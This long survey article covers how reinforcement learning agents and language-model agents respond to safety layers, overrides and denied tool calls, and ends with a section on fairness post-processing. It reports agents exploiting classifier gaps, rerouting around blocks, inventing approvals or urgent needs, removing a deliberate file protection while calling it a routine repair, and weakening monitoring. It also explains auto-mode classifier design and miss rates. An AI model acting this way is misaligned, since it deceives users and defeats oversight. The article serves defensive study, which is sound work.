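Langlois and Everitt conclude that the Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents are arguably the most preferable in Simulation-Oversight, although they receive the least reward. A supervisor who repeatedly has to stop the same exploit can see that the reward function is wrong, but the evolved policy passes every check, so the supervisor gets no such warning.

Ignoring overrides during training seems right for a system in development, where someone can respond to them by correcting the reward and training again. It is less convincing for a system already in use, because only someone who reads the record of overrides will see the flaw. The policy also keeps proposing the forbidden action, so safety depends permanently on the layer. If a delivery robot proposes crossing a lawn every morning and the layer misses 1% of attempts, the robot will cross it three or four times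 a year. An algorithm that learns from overrides might teach the robot to use the pavement, in which case it would never cross the lawn, or teach it when the layer fails, in which case it might cross every day. The case for ignoring overrides depends on which of these the robot would learn.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that ignoring what one knows about overrides is generally suboptimal. Developers who compare several training methods and keep the one with the best results will therefore tend to discard methods that ignore overrides, even if they don't intend to. In Simulation-Oversight, they would pick the evolution strategy.

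Kenton, Everitt and colleagues also raise a more technical doubt. Langlois and Everitt had used causal diagrams to work out which algorithms give an agent an incentive to escape overrides. Kenton and colleagues later showed that one such diagram, of a content recommender, can support opposite conclusions depending on how a reader interprets its variables. They redrew the diagram for overridden actions to remove an ambiguity. This is a reason to be careful with the diagrams, but the convergence proofs and the experiments don't rely on them.

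### When the supervisor is a classifier

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders and colleagues ran an early experiment on a learned supervisor. A person watched a reinforcement learning agent play Atari games for about four hours and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe, which the researchers had defined for each game. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions and had it take over the blocking while the agent kept learning.

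The classifier prevented all the catastrophes that were simple to recognize, but it only reduced the number of more complex ones. Langlois and Everitt describe the agent as learning to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The networks were small by today's standards and the games were simple, so the result mainly shows that ordinary trial and error can find a classifier's gaps.

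### Why training may not unlearn a blocked proposal

The table-based algorithms score each action separately, but a robot usually picks from a continuous range of speeds or steering angles, and its safety layer often works by projection. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) studied how projection affects learning.

With projection and a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second, proposals of 2.0 and 2.5 earn the robot the same reward as 1.5. Many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how good each proposal is. A perfect critic would learn that

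Q(s, 1.5) = Q(s, 2.0) = Q(s, 2.5).

Training improves the policy by moving its proposals in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Above the limit the estimate is flat, so training does not lower a proposal of 2.5, even if the best speed is 1.2. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*.

Engineers can instead treat the layer as part of the policy and calculate how the executed action responds to a small change in the proposal. The same problem then arises in the layer, because above the limit a small change in the proposal doesn't change the executed speed. In the experiments with TD3, an algorithm whose policy always gives the same action in the same state, this version often did worse. The researchers attribute this to imperfect critics, whose estimates are rarely completely flat, whereas the calculated response above the limit is always zero.

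The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the layer intervenes:

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)².

With w set to 1, the penalty is 0.25 for proposing 2.0 and 1 for proposing 2.5, so training again pushes the policy to slow down. Markgraf and colleagues tested penalties on four simulated tasks. With A2C, an algorithm that chooses its actions partly at random, the penalties helped a great deal in balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a small drone, and slightly in managing a building's energy use. They made results slightly worse in a navigation task, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles. Large values of w seriously hurt performance in the pendulum task.

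This kind of penalty applies when the safety layer intervenes, rather than when the agent causes harm. If the layer is reliable, this is equivalent to penalizing harm. If the layer has gaps, the agent receives no penalty for harmful actions the layer misses, so the penalty gives it a stronger incentive to use those gaps than it had before.

### Taking the shield away

Several recent experiments compare training with and without a safety layer, and the results are mostly good while the layer is in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no safety violations in two tasks when the agent trained with a filter that had strict guarantees. The agent's final performance was no worse than without a filter, provided the filter was permissive enough, and in one task it was clearly better. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes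 an agent that can slip into lava on its way to a goal. Without a shield, the agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

Researchers disagree about whether engineers can then remove the layer. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) states that engineers may discard a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, but recommends keeping it if that policy has no safety guarantee of its own. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead describes a method for robots that requires the same filter in training and in use. The policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides by the filter.

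There are good reasons to expect an agent to depend on its supervisor. One is action aliasing, since a policy that was never penalized for its unsafe proposals will still make them. Another is missing experience. Chen points out that if a supervisor always blocks a certain action in a certain state, the agent never observes where it leads, and the usual guarantee that Q-learning finds the best policy no longer applies. The action's score stays at whatever value the software initially gave it, which makes the policy's behaviour hard to predict once the supervisor is removed. A rule that depends on the agent's route, such as Chen's ban on two right turns in a row, can avoid this problem, because the robot still makes every turn on some visits and can learn its value.

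*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* tested the two causes separately. The policy that collided in 98.3% of episodes without its filter steered simulated robots across an arena. The researchers had trained it with an algorithm called SAC, which learned from the actions the policy proposed. Another algorithm, IQL, learned only from the safe actions the robots carried out. The researchers also tried adding *distillation*, in which they generated thousands of near-collisions, recorded the action the filter would take in each, and trained the policy to copy those actions.

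| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 7% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2% |

Learning from executed actions removed most of the problem for three robots, the number used in training. It did not help with 16, because the filter had kept the robots out of crowded near-collisions and the policy had no experience of them. Distillation provided that experience but slightly reduced performance. In the three-robot test, the distilled policies reached 93% to 95% of their goals, compared with almost 100% for the others. The filter itself achieved only 95%, so some of that loss comes from avoiding collisions in a crowded arena.

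The researchers compared their method with an earlier one that penalizes a policy for needing the filter and for approaching an obstacle too fast. The earlier method did nearly as well with a single robot but much worse with three robots and four obstacles. Under the same conditions as the table, its robots collided in 44% of episodes and reached only 11% of their goals, probably because every route across the arena passes close to something.

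Q-learning also credits the executed action, yet it keeps proposing the forbidden one. The results differ because Q-learning takes the highest score of any action in the table, including one that the supervisor once failed to block and that earned a good reward. IQL considers only actions that appear in its data, which included no unsafe ones because this filter blocked them all.

### From small tables to large models

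Simulation-Oversight has three states and three actions. The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa require the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly. A language model cannot do this because its "state" is all the text so far.

Developers also train language models with other algorithms, mostly *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a toy problem with three options worth 1, 0 and −1, where the override makes an option less likely the more strongly the policy prefers it. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always proposed the best option and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to propose mostly the worst option, so that the override would usually pick the best one, and averaged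 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals about evenly between the best and middle options and averaged −0.54, the lowest result. It neither ignored the override as Q-learning did nor took advantage of it, and Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation to future work.

Which action gets the credit probably matters for language models too. Their reinforcement learning typically changes the probability of the text that the model itself wrote, according to the reward that followed. If a filter acts between the text and the reward, its effect becomes part of the environment, and training favours whatever earns the most with the filter in place. That would put language models closer to the evolution strategy than to Q-learning, though none of these experiments tested a language model. Training a language model against a detector can produce either honesty or evasion.

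All of these results are about learning, which stops when developers freeze the parameters. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By this definition, the training process is usually an agent, but the finished policy is not, because it will keep doing what it learned even if someone adds a new override. A language model is a partial exception because it can receive information about an override as text.

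## How language-model agents respond to denied actions

A language-model agent can change course after a veto without any further training, because it works in a loop. The model writes a *tool call*, for example a request to edit a file or send an email, and the software around the model passes the call to the safety layer. If the layer permits the call, the software runs it and adds the result to the *context*, the text that the model reads before it writes anything else. If the layer refuses, the software adds the refusal instead. The model then draws its next call from

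π(next call | task, call 1, result 1, …, call n, refusal).

After a denial, the task is still in the context, so the model keeps planning toward it with one option fewer. According to the nearest unblocked strategy argument, it will then try a close variant of the blocked action. Unlike resampling, where the software draws again from an unchanged distribution, a denial changes the distribution of the model's next action, so the wording of the denial can matter a great deal.

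### Five kinds of response

Suppose an AI office assistant has to send a sales report to a client, and a safety layer blocks any external email that a manager has not approved.

| Response | What the assistant does next |
|---|---|
| Retrying | Sends the same email again |
| Rerouting | Gets the report to the client by a path the layer does not cover |
| Inventing a justification | States that a manager approved the email, when nobody did |
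| Asking | Asks the user or a manager for approval |
| Giving up | Stops, and either reports the block or claims to have finished |

When an agent is denied one way of sending a report to a client, trying another way may comply with the rule or evade it. If the company only wants clients to get reports through a secure portal, using the portal is the right response. If the client should not have the figures yet, every other method breaks the rule too. An agent that receives only "permission denied" cannot tell which of these rules applies.

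Retrying is common when agents get no explanation. In the *LEANGUARD* tests, one small model made about 1.9 attempts at each denied action when the refusal gave no reason, and 1.4 when it gave one. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on computers with restricted network access. They estimate that 62% of the blocked connections went to an address the layer had already blocked in the same run. This is weak evidence that the agents themselves persist, because some of the programs they use retry failed downloads automatically. The agents made no repeat attempts after errors that looked final, such as a failed write to a read-only disk.

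*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested three models on 100 real coding sessions, each cut off partway through. The model under test continued the work while another AI model played the user and the computer. In one scenario, the task required changing a file that the computer reported was read-only. Each of the three models took steps to get past the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. The models had no written rule against changing the file, so many of these runs may have been attempts to fix what looked like a fault.

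There is less evidence about whether agents respond by asking the user. In the *LEANGUARD* tests, 338 of the 1,702 calls that the layer stopped were changes the customer had not confirmed, so the agent could have asked for confirmation. But even when the refusal gave a reason, agents went on to meet the missing requirement, of any kind, for only 9.1% of denied actions, though some of the others had no remedy.

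Giving up can be the right response if the agent is honest about it. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), when a tool that the task needs keeps failing, an agent passes if it reports the failure and states that it cannot complete the task. It fails if it works around the failure and presents the result as complete, or if it makes up the missing information. Davidovich and colleagues may have seen agents make up missing information in a task that required them to download a dataset and count its tokens. The restrictions made this impossible, but in 13 runs the agents submitted the correct number anyway, perhaps from memory, and the automatic grader accepted it.

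Whether a refusal leads an agent to give up also depends on the model. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, the three agents that usually declined unanswerable questions after the search tool refused declined only 32.3% of the time when the prompt alone told them to. Two of Anthropic's larger models declined more often with the prompt instruction (17.3%) than after the tool refused (3.2%).

The clearest case of an invented justification comes from *MENTOR*, in which Anand and colleagues tested agents on tasks governed by company manuals. One manual allowed business class on short flights only for an urgent business need. The user asked for business class but gave no such reason, so the agent should have booked economy. When an agent requested business class, the booking tool rejected the request with a message that mentioned the exception for urgent needs. Agents with no guard often responded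 by making up an urgent need.

### Auto mode

An invented justification can also mislead a safety layer that reads it. Anthropic accounted for this in auto mode, introduced in March 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code. Until then, Claude Code by default asked users to approve commands and file changes, and they accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a language-model classifier took over most of these decisions.

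Calls that only read information skip the classifier, as do edits to files inside the user's project. All other calls go to a fast first stage that outputs only yes or no and is biased toward blocking. If it flags a call, a second stage reasons longer about the same information and can allow it.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
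|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the calls that the first stage flagged, so it can correct false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It also releases some dangerous calls, which raises the miss rate.

An *overeager* action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, for example by using a password it happened to find. The 52 test cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. A 17% miss rate is only about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

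The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's messages so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier that the user had already approved an action. It also removes tool results, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page. When Anthropic tried leaving both in, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls had the fewest misses, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier sometimes cannot check where a detail came from. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

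In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. It treated vague requests, such as one to clean up a proposed code change, as permission for drastic steps that the user had not mentioned.

After a refusal, the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to bypass the block. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and escalates to a person. If no person is available, the software ends the process.

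A limit is necessary because, as with resampling, each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If it missed each harmful attempt independently with probability 17%, it would catch three in a row with probability 0.83³, or about 57%, and 20 in a row with probability 0.83²⁰, or about 2%. These figures probably overstate the risk from plain repetition, because the classifier gets nearly the same evidence each time. They are more realistic for an agent whose attempts differ substantially.

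Letting the agent continue also makes false alarms tolerable. At a rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 200 calls has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, but each usually leads only to a retry. Refusals are fairly frequent in practice. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a technology company, included one.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which a guard gives the agent corrective feedback and alerts a person if the agent runs out of retries. The guard rescued 19.9% of failed tasks, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Most of these failures were ordinary mistakes, such as skipping a step or choosing the wrong tool, so the result is weak evidence about agents that reroute.

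### Auto mode compared with human approvers

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

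Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. When Anthropic gave auto mode the same commands, it blocked 937, or 89.0%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught only 6 commands that auto mode let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose data is at risk. The commands were also easier to recognize than many overeager actions, which look like reasonable problem-solving. Still, the testers behaved much like real users, who by then were approving 97% of requests. Users can be more careful when the question warrants it, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes.

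Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

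### What enforced restrictions cost

Auto mode gives the agent a reason for each refusal, but agents in the *Permission Denied* experiments received only ordinary system errors. Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 agents, each consisting of a model and the software that runs it, on 89 programming tasks. Under the strictest restrictions, the operating system denied the agents administrator rights and let them write to only a small part of the disk and reach only approved internet addresses.

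Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The agent whose success rate fell least had the largest increase in cost.

| Agent | Success lost, all 89 tasks | Added cost, all 89 tasks | Success lost, 82 solvable tasks | Added cost, 82 solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 7.1 points | 167% | 2.4 points | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.0 points | 16% | 12.2 points | 9% |
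| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.3 points | 21% | 13.5 points | 20% |

The two losses diverge because an agent that keeps looking for another way after a block spends more but sometimes succeeds, while one that soon submits a poor solution spends little and fails. Grok 4.5 mostly kept looking. On the seven tasks that had no solution within the restrictions, its spending rose from about $1.30 to about $48 per round of tests, which accounts for 60% of its added cost. GPT-5.6 Luna is a much cheaper model, and its spending on the same tasks rose from $0.74 to $1.78.

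The same separation between cost and success appeared when the researchers ran a single agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, on two tasks, 100 times each with the restrictions and 100 times each without. The restrictions roughly tripled the median cost of both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and attributed almost all of the extra cost to the agent building substitutes for what the restrictions blocked. Success depended on whether the substitute worked. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so cost reflected how much work the agent put into the substitute.

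Very few agents gave up early. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

In these tests, persistence was mostly useful, because the restrictions limited the agents' methods and the results were harmless. The same persistence would be a problem if a rule were meant to prevent the result itself.

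### Refusals that name a permitted next step

A guard can make an agent less compliant with the rules the guard is supposed to enforce. Anand and colleagues tested Gemma 4, a small open model, on a set of office tasks. It completed 51% of them correctly in all five attempts without a guard, but only 28% with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each tool call against the manual.

Part of the reason is that the agent got stuck. On an airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 of Gemma 4's calls in a row, including requests that only looked up information. It kept repeating that the agent needed the user's confirmation, which the manual required only for certain actions. DynaGuard had no record of the calls it had blocked, so it gave the same answer each time, and the agent cycled through the same three calls until the run ended.

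Correct refusals can also leave an agent stuck. AgentSpec, which enforces fixed rules, blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest an alternative. In 5 of those runs, the agent never booked a flight.

When MENTOR refuses an action, it quotes the relevant part of the manual and suggests a specific call that the rules permit. For the business-class request, it suggests the same booking in economy, which gives the agent an action it can take instead of a reminder of the exception. The agent still invented an urgent need in only one run, and MENTOR blocked it because the user's request had not mentioned one.

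| Guard | Office tasks that Gemma 4 completed correctly in all five attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| DynaGuard | 28% |
| AgentSpec | 62% |
| MENTOR | 72% |

AgentSpec's rules came from the same automated process as MENTOR's, so the gap between 62% and 72% gives a rough idea of how much guidance adds, though the two systems also express and check rules differently. On the same tasks, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini from 62% to 77% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 64% to 72%.

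Some of this improvement comes from MENTOR doing part of the agent's planning. MENTOR works out which step should come next using formal rules, which a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, translated from the manual beforehand. This translation requires a company to have a written procedure for the task.

Guidance also helps only if the model follows it. In one test, Llama 3.1, an older small model, had to check what food was in stock before giving any to a patient. MENTOR blocked its attempt to skip the check and suggested the right call, but the model repeated the blocked one and ended the run without treating the patient. The model completed the task with another version of MENTOR, which masks forbidden calls as the model writes them and makes the suggested ones more likely.

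*LEANGUARD* reports more modest results. Telling agents which rule they had violated and giving them a hint raised task success to 70.9%, from 68.9% with a bare refusal, a difference that could easily be chance. A program also searched for permitted versions of 252 denied calls whose only problem was a wrong detail, and found one for 88 of them. The agents never saw these versions, but in 22 of the 88 cases the agent later made the same call on its own. Sixteen of those 22 tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging, but agents that found the permitted call unaided may have been the ones that were doing well anyway.

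A guard that gives feedback still helps little if it fails to detect the danger. In *OSGUARD*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested an agent on 45 ordinary computer tasks that each had both a safe solution and a tempting unsafe one. The agent finished 37.8% of the tasks unsafely with no guard and 33.3% with the best guard, which returned feedback and let the agent try again. The difference was two tasks, and neither became a safe success. The same guard had classified 79.9% of individual actions correctly in a separate test, but it did much worse on actions from tasks like these.

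### Three explanations for rerouting

An agent may get past a block because it mistakes the refusal for a technical fault. It may also understand the rule but give more weight to finishing the user's task. Or it may have a learned objective that conflicts with what the user wants, and the rule prevents it from pursuing that objective.

These three explanations are easy to confuse because a single rerouted action can look the same under all of them. The nearest unblocked strategy argument doesn't distinguish them either, because it applies whenever the agent ranks some blocked outcome highly, and that outcome can be finishing the user's task. Changing the situation gives better evidence of which explanation is correct.

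| Change | If the agent is confused | If it is overeager | If its objective conflicts with the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the rule clearly | Rerouting stops | Rerouting may continue | Rerouting may continue |
| Offer a permitted way to finish the task | The agent takes it | The agent takes it | The agent may ignore it |
| Cancel the task | Rerouting stops | Rerouting stops | Rerouting may continue |
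| Make the agent believe nobody is monitoring it | Little change | Little change | Rerouting may increase |

Lim and Neo made the first of these changes by repeating the read-only file scenario with a written project rule that prohibited editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had almost always got past the protection, no longer did so in any session. Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of them, its reasoning included, "I'm told not to modify it, I need to work around it."

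Confusion therefore cannot explain everything Kimi K3 did. It may not fully explain the other two models' behaviour either, because a written rule both clears up confusion and gives the model an instruction to obey. In one session without the written rule, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified the protection as deliberate, removed it anyway and told the user this was a routine repair.

Other evidence suggests that agents rely heavily on written limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so an agent usually has to infer it from context. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that removing an explicit statement of what the user had authorized raised Claude Code's rate of overeager actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

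The *MENTOR* results are relevant to the second change. When the refusal suggested an economy booking, agents almost never invented an urgent need. This is much more consistent with an agent trying to complete the booking than with one that independently prefers business class.

Evidence for a conflicting objective is thin. Anthropic lists misalignment among the possible causes of dangerous actions but wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them, which could fit either overeagerness or a conflicting objective. None of the experiments above made the two changes that would best distinguish these explanations: cancelling the task and varying whether the agent believed anyone was monitoring it.

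The remedy depends on why the agent behaved as it did. Clearer refusals should be enough for a confused agent, while an overeager one may need training that changes how it weighs rules against completing its task. If an agent's objective conflicts with the user's, its explanations and requests for approval are unreliable, so the safety layer has to work without its cooperation.

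## Correcting a predictor's outputs compared with constrained training

Researchers have compared adding a layer with retraining most directly in fair classification, where both approaches can aim for the same measurable target. *Post-processing* leaves a trained predictor unchanged and adjusts its decisions, usually by changing the score a person needs for a favorable one. *Constrained training* builds the fairness requirement into training, which changes the predictor's parameters.

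### Equalized odds and group-specific thresholds

The usual target is *equalized odds*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), along with a post-processing method for achieving it. A predictor satisfies equalized odds if, among people with the same true outcome Y, its decision Ŷ is independent of the protected attribute A. For yes-or-no decisions about two groups, this means

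Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

In lending, the chance of approval must be the same in both groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. A looser version, *equal opportunity*, requires this only for people who would repay. Neither version requires equal approval rates overall, so a lender that predicted every outcome perfectly would always satisfy both.

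Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100. In each group, half the applicants would repay and half would default, and scores are spread evenly within each range.

| | Score below 40 | 40 to 60 | Above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, would repay | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Group 0, would default | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Group 1, would repay | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Group 1, would default | 60% | 30% | 10% |

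A single cutoff of 40 makes the fewest mistakes, but it approves 90% of the repayers in group 0 and only 80% of those in group 1. Using separate cutoffs, called *group-specific thresholds*, can satisfy equal opportunity: raising group 0's cutoff to 50 lowers its rate to 80%, the same as group 1's.

Equalized odds is harder to reach because the score is less accurate for group 1. No pair of cutoffs can equalize the approval rates for both repayers and defaulters, unless the lender approves everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues therefore randomize some decisions. In group 0, the lender approves everyone who scores above 60 and a random third of the rest, which gives the same rates as a cutoff of 40 does in group 1.

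| Rule | Repayers approved (group 0 / group 1) | Defaulters approved (group 0 / group 1) | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 90% / 80% | 20% / 40% | 22.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 80% / 80% | 15% / 40% | 23.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80% / 80% | 40% / 40% | 30% |

Nobody in group 1 gets a different decision under any of these rules. The lender reaches equality entirely by making worse decisions about group 0, which is a form of leveling down. Hardt and colleagues defend the requirement on the grounds that the lender bears the cost of its inaccurate score, and so has a reason to collect data that would predict group 1 better. They recommend post-processing only when better data is no longer an option.

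"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" estimated the cost of fairness rules to a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. A single cutoff for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Requiring equal opportunity reduced this to 92.8%, equalized odds to 80.2%, and equal approval rates to 69.8%.

Equalized odds also depends on a trustworthy record of outcomes. If managers have always marked down one group of job applicants, a predictor that perfectly matches their ratings satisfies equalized odds but reproduces their prejudice.

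### A case where correction fails

A post-processing step can use only the information that the predictor outputs. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where this limit makes the corrected predictor useless. Suppose half of all borrowers repay. The protected attribute A matches the outcome 90% of the time, and one other feature X, say payment history, matches it 80% of the time. Among people with the same outcome, A and X are unrelated.

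1. Ordinary training minimizes mistakes. When A and X disagree, A is more likely to be right, so the predictor follows A and ignores X. It is wrong 10% of the time.
2. The post-processing step receives the prediction and A, which are now the same number. It has no way to tell repayers from defaulters within a group.
3. To satisfy equalized odds, it must approve the same share of both groups, so it is wrong half the time, no better than a coin toss.
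4. Constrained training can use X instead. X is equally accurate in both groups, so this predictor satisfies equalized odds and is wrong only 20% of the time.

More generally, for any ε below ¼, if A is wrong with probability ε and X with probability 2ε, constrained training has an error rate of at most 2ε, while the error rate of correction stays at 50%.

The correction fails because the first predictor discarded X when it reduced everything to a yes or no. If it had given each person's probability of repaying instead, the scores would have been as follows.

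| | Poor payment history (X = 0) | Good payment history (X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 3% | 31% |
| Group 1 | 69% | 97% |

Cutoffs of 20% for group 0 and 80% for group 1 approve exactly the people with a good payment history, so post-processing now does as well as constrained training.

Using probabilities does not help if the model cannot include X. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues limit how many features a linear model can use. The model again uses only A, so everyone in a group gets the same score and no cutoff can separate them. The researchers conclude that developers should include the fairness requirement in training and then correct any remaining gap with fresh data. But they also prove that learning a fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally hard in general, so practical methods have to use a weaker requirement or an approximation.

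### Why a good score is enough

Hardt and colleagues had already proved that post-processing works well when the score is close to ideal. The ideal score is a person's true probability of repaying, given everything in the application, including the protected attribute. Once a lender has this score and the person's group, the rest of the application adds no information about repayment.

A lender can therefore imitate any fair predictor using only each applicant's score and group. For each applicant, it draws a random application from people with the same score and group, and makes the decision the fair predictor would make on that application. The error rates in each group match the fair predictor's, so constrained training can't do better than the best correction of an ideal score.

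For a real score, the theorem limits how much the correction can lose:

expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss under equalized odds + 2√2 × d.

Among people in the same group with the same outcome, the share above a given cutoff can differ between the real score and the ideal score. The largest such difference, over all groups, outcomes and cutoffs, is d. If d is 0.01 and each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the error rate after post-processing is at most 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best fair predictor. In the payment-history example, the yes-or-no predictor gives everyone in group 0 a score of 0, while their ideal scores are 3% or 31%. With a cutoff of 1%, the share of the group above it is 0 on the real score and 1 on the ideal score. So d is 1, its highest possible value, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

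In *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, Alabdulmohsin (2020) extended the argument to a wider set of fairness requirements. The most accurate fair rule still applies a separate cutoff to the ideal score for each group, sometimes with a random choice for people exactly at the cutoff.

### Unprocessing and the 11,000 models

Whether real scores are close enough to ideal is an empirical question. Many papers had reported methods that beat post-processing, but *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that the comparisons were often unfair for two reasons.

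Constrained training usually reaches only approximate equality, while researchers typically used post-processing to reach exact equality. In the lending example, allowing gaps of up to 10 points reduces wrong decisions from 30% to 25%, so an approximate method would look better than an exact one for that reason alone. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a version of post-processing that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

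The competing methods also often started from different underlying models, some more accurate than others. To separate a model's accuracy from the effect of its fairness method, Cruz and Hardt introduced *unprocessing*, which takes a model trained for fairness and resets its group thresholds to maximize accuracy alone. If an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a 30-point gap between groups, and a constrained model is 80% accurate with a 5-point gap, neither is plainly better. But if unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy only to 81%, its scores are less accurate than the ordinary model's. The ordinary model should then do at least as well as the constrained one when post-processed to a 5-point gap.

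Cruz and Hardt tested this prediction on 11,000 models. They combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods wherever compatible, and also ran each type alone, which gave 20 setups. They trained 50 versions of each setup for each of 11 tests. Ten tests used US Census survey data on five subjects, such as income and employment, with either two or four racial groups. The other used a survey of medical care.

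In each test, the researchers unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate, ignoring fairness. They then adjusted that model's thresholds for each group to meet each permitted gap between groups, and measured the results on new data. This single model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Finding the thresholds usually took seconds, while the slowest constrained methods took 10 to 100 times as long to train as an ordinary model.

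This is strong evidence for thresholds, but fairness methods can still help. In three of the five Census tasks with four racial groups, the most accurate model used a fairness method. The method helped by making the scores more accurate, perhaps because it used more computation, and adjusting thresholds could then achieve whatever level of fairness was needed.

The result is also limited to tabular data, where standard methods probably produce scores close to ideal, and to cases where each person's protected attribute is known at the time of the decision. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, report similarly good results under the same two conditions. Their thresholds approximately satisfied three fairness criteria at once and reduced accuracy by little more than necessary.

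Thresholds can still do harm if engineers apply them carelessly. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a widely used tool on models for lending, healthcare, education and other areas. The tool narrowed the gap between groups' rates of positive predictions in 9 of the 14 cases where it began above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it began below 5. All five failures with large gaps became improvements when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds using data the model had not trained on. Cruz and Hardt had used separate data from the start, which may partly explain why their results differed.

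Narla also found that identical runs gave different results because the tool makes some decisions at random. Fixing the random seed made the runs repeatable but does not give an applicant a better reason for a refusal.

### Using the attribute only in training

Some constrained methods use the protected attribute in training but not in decisions, which helps if a company isn't allowed to ask for it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that these methods can treat people within the same group unfairly. A model that isn't given people's sex can equalize results between men and women only by using proxies for it.

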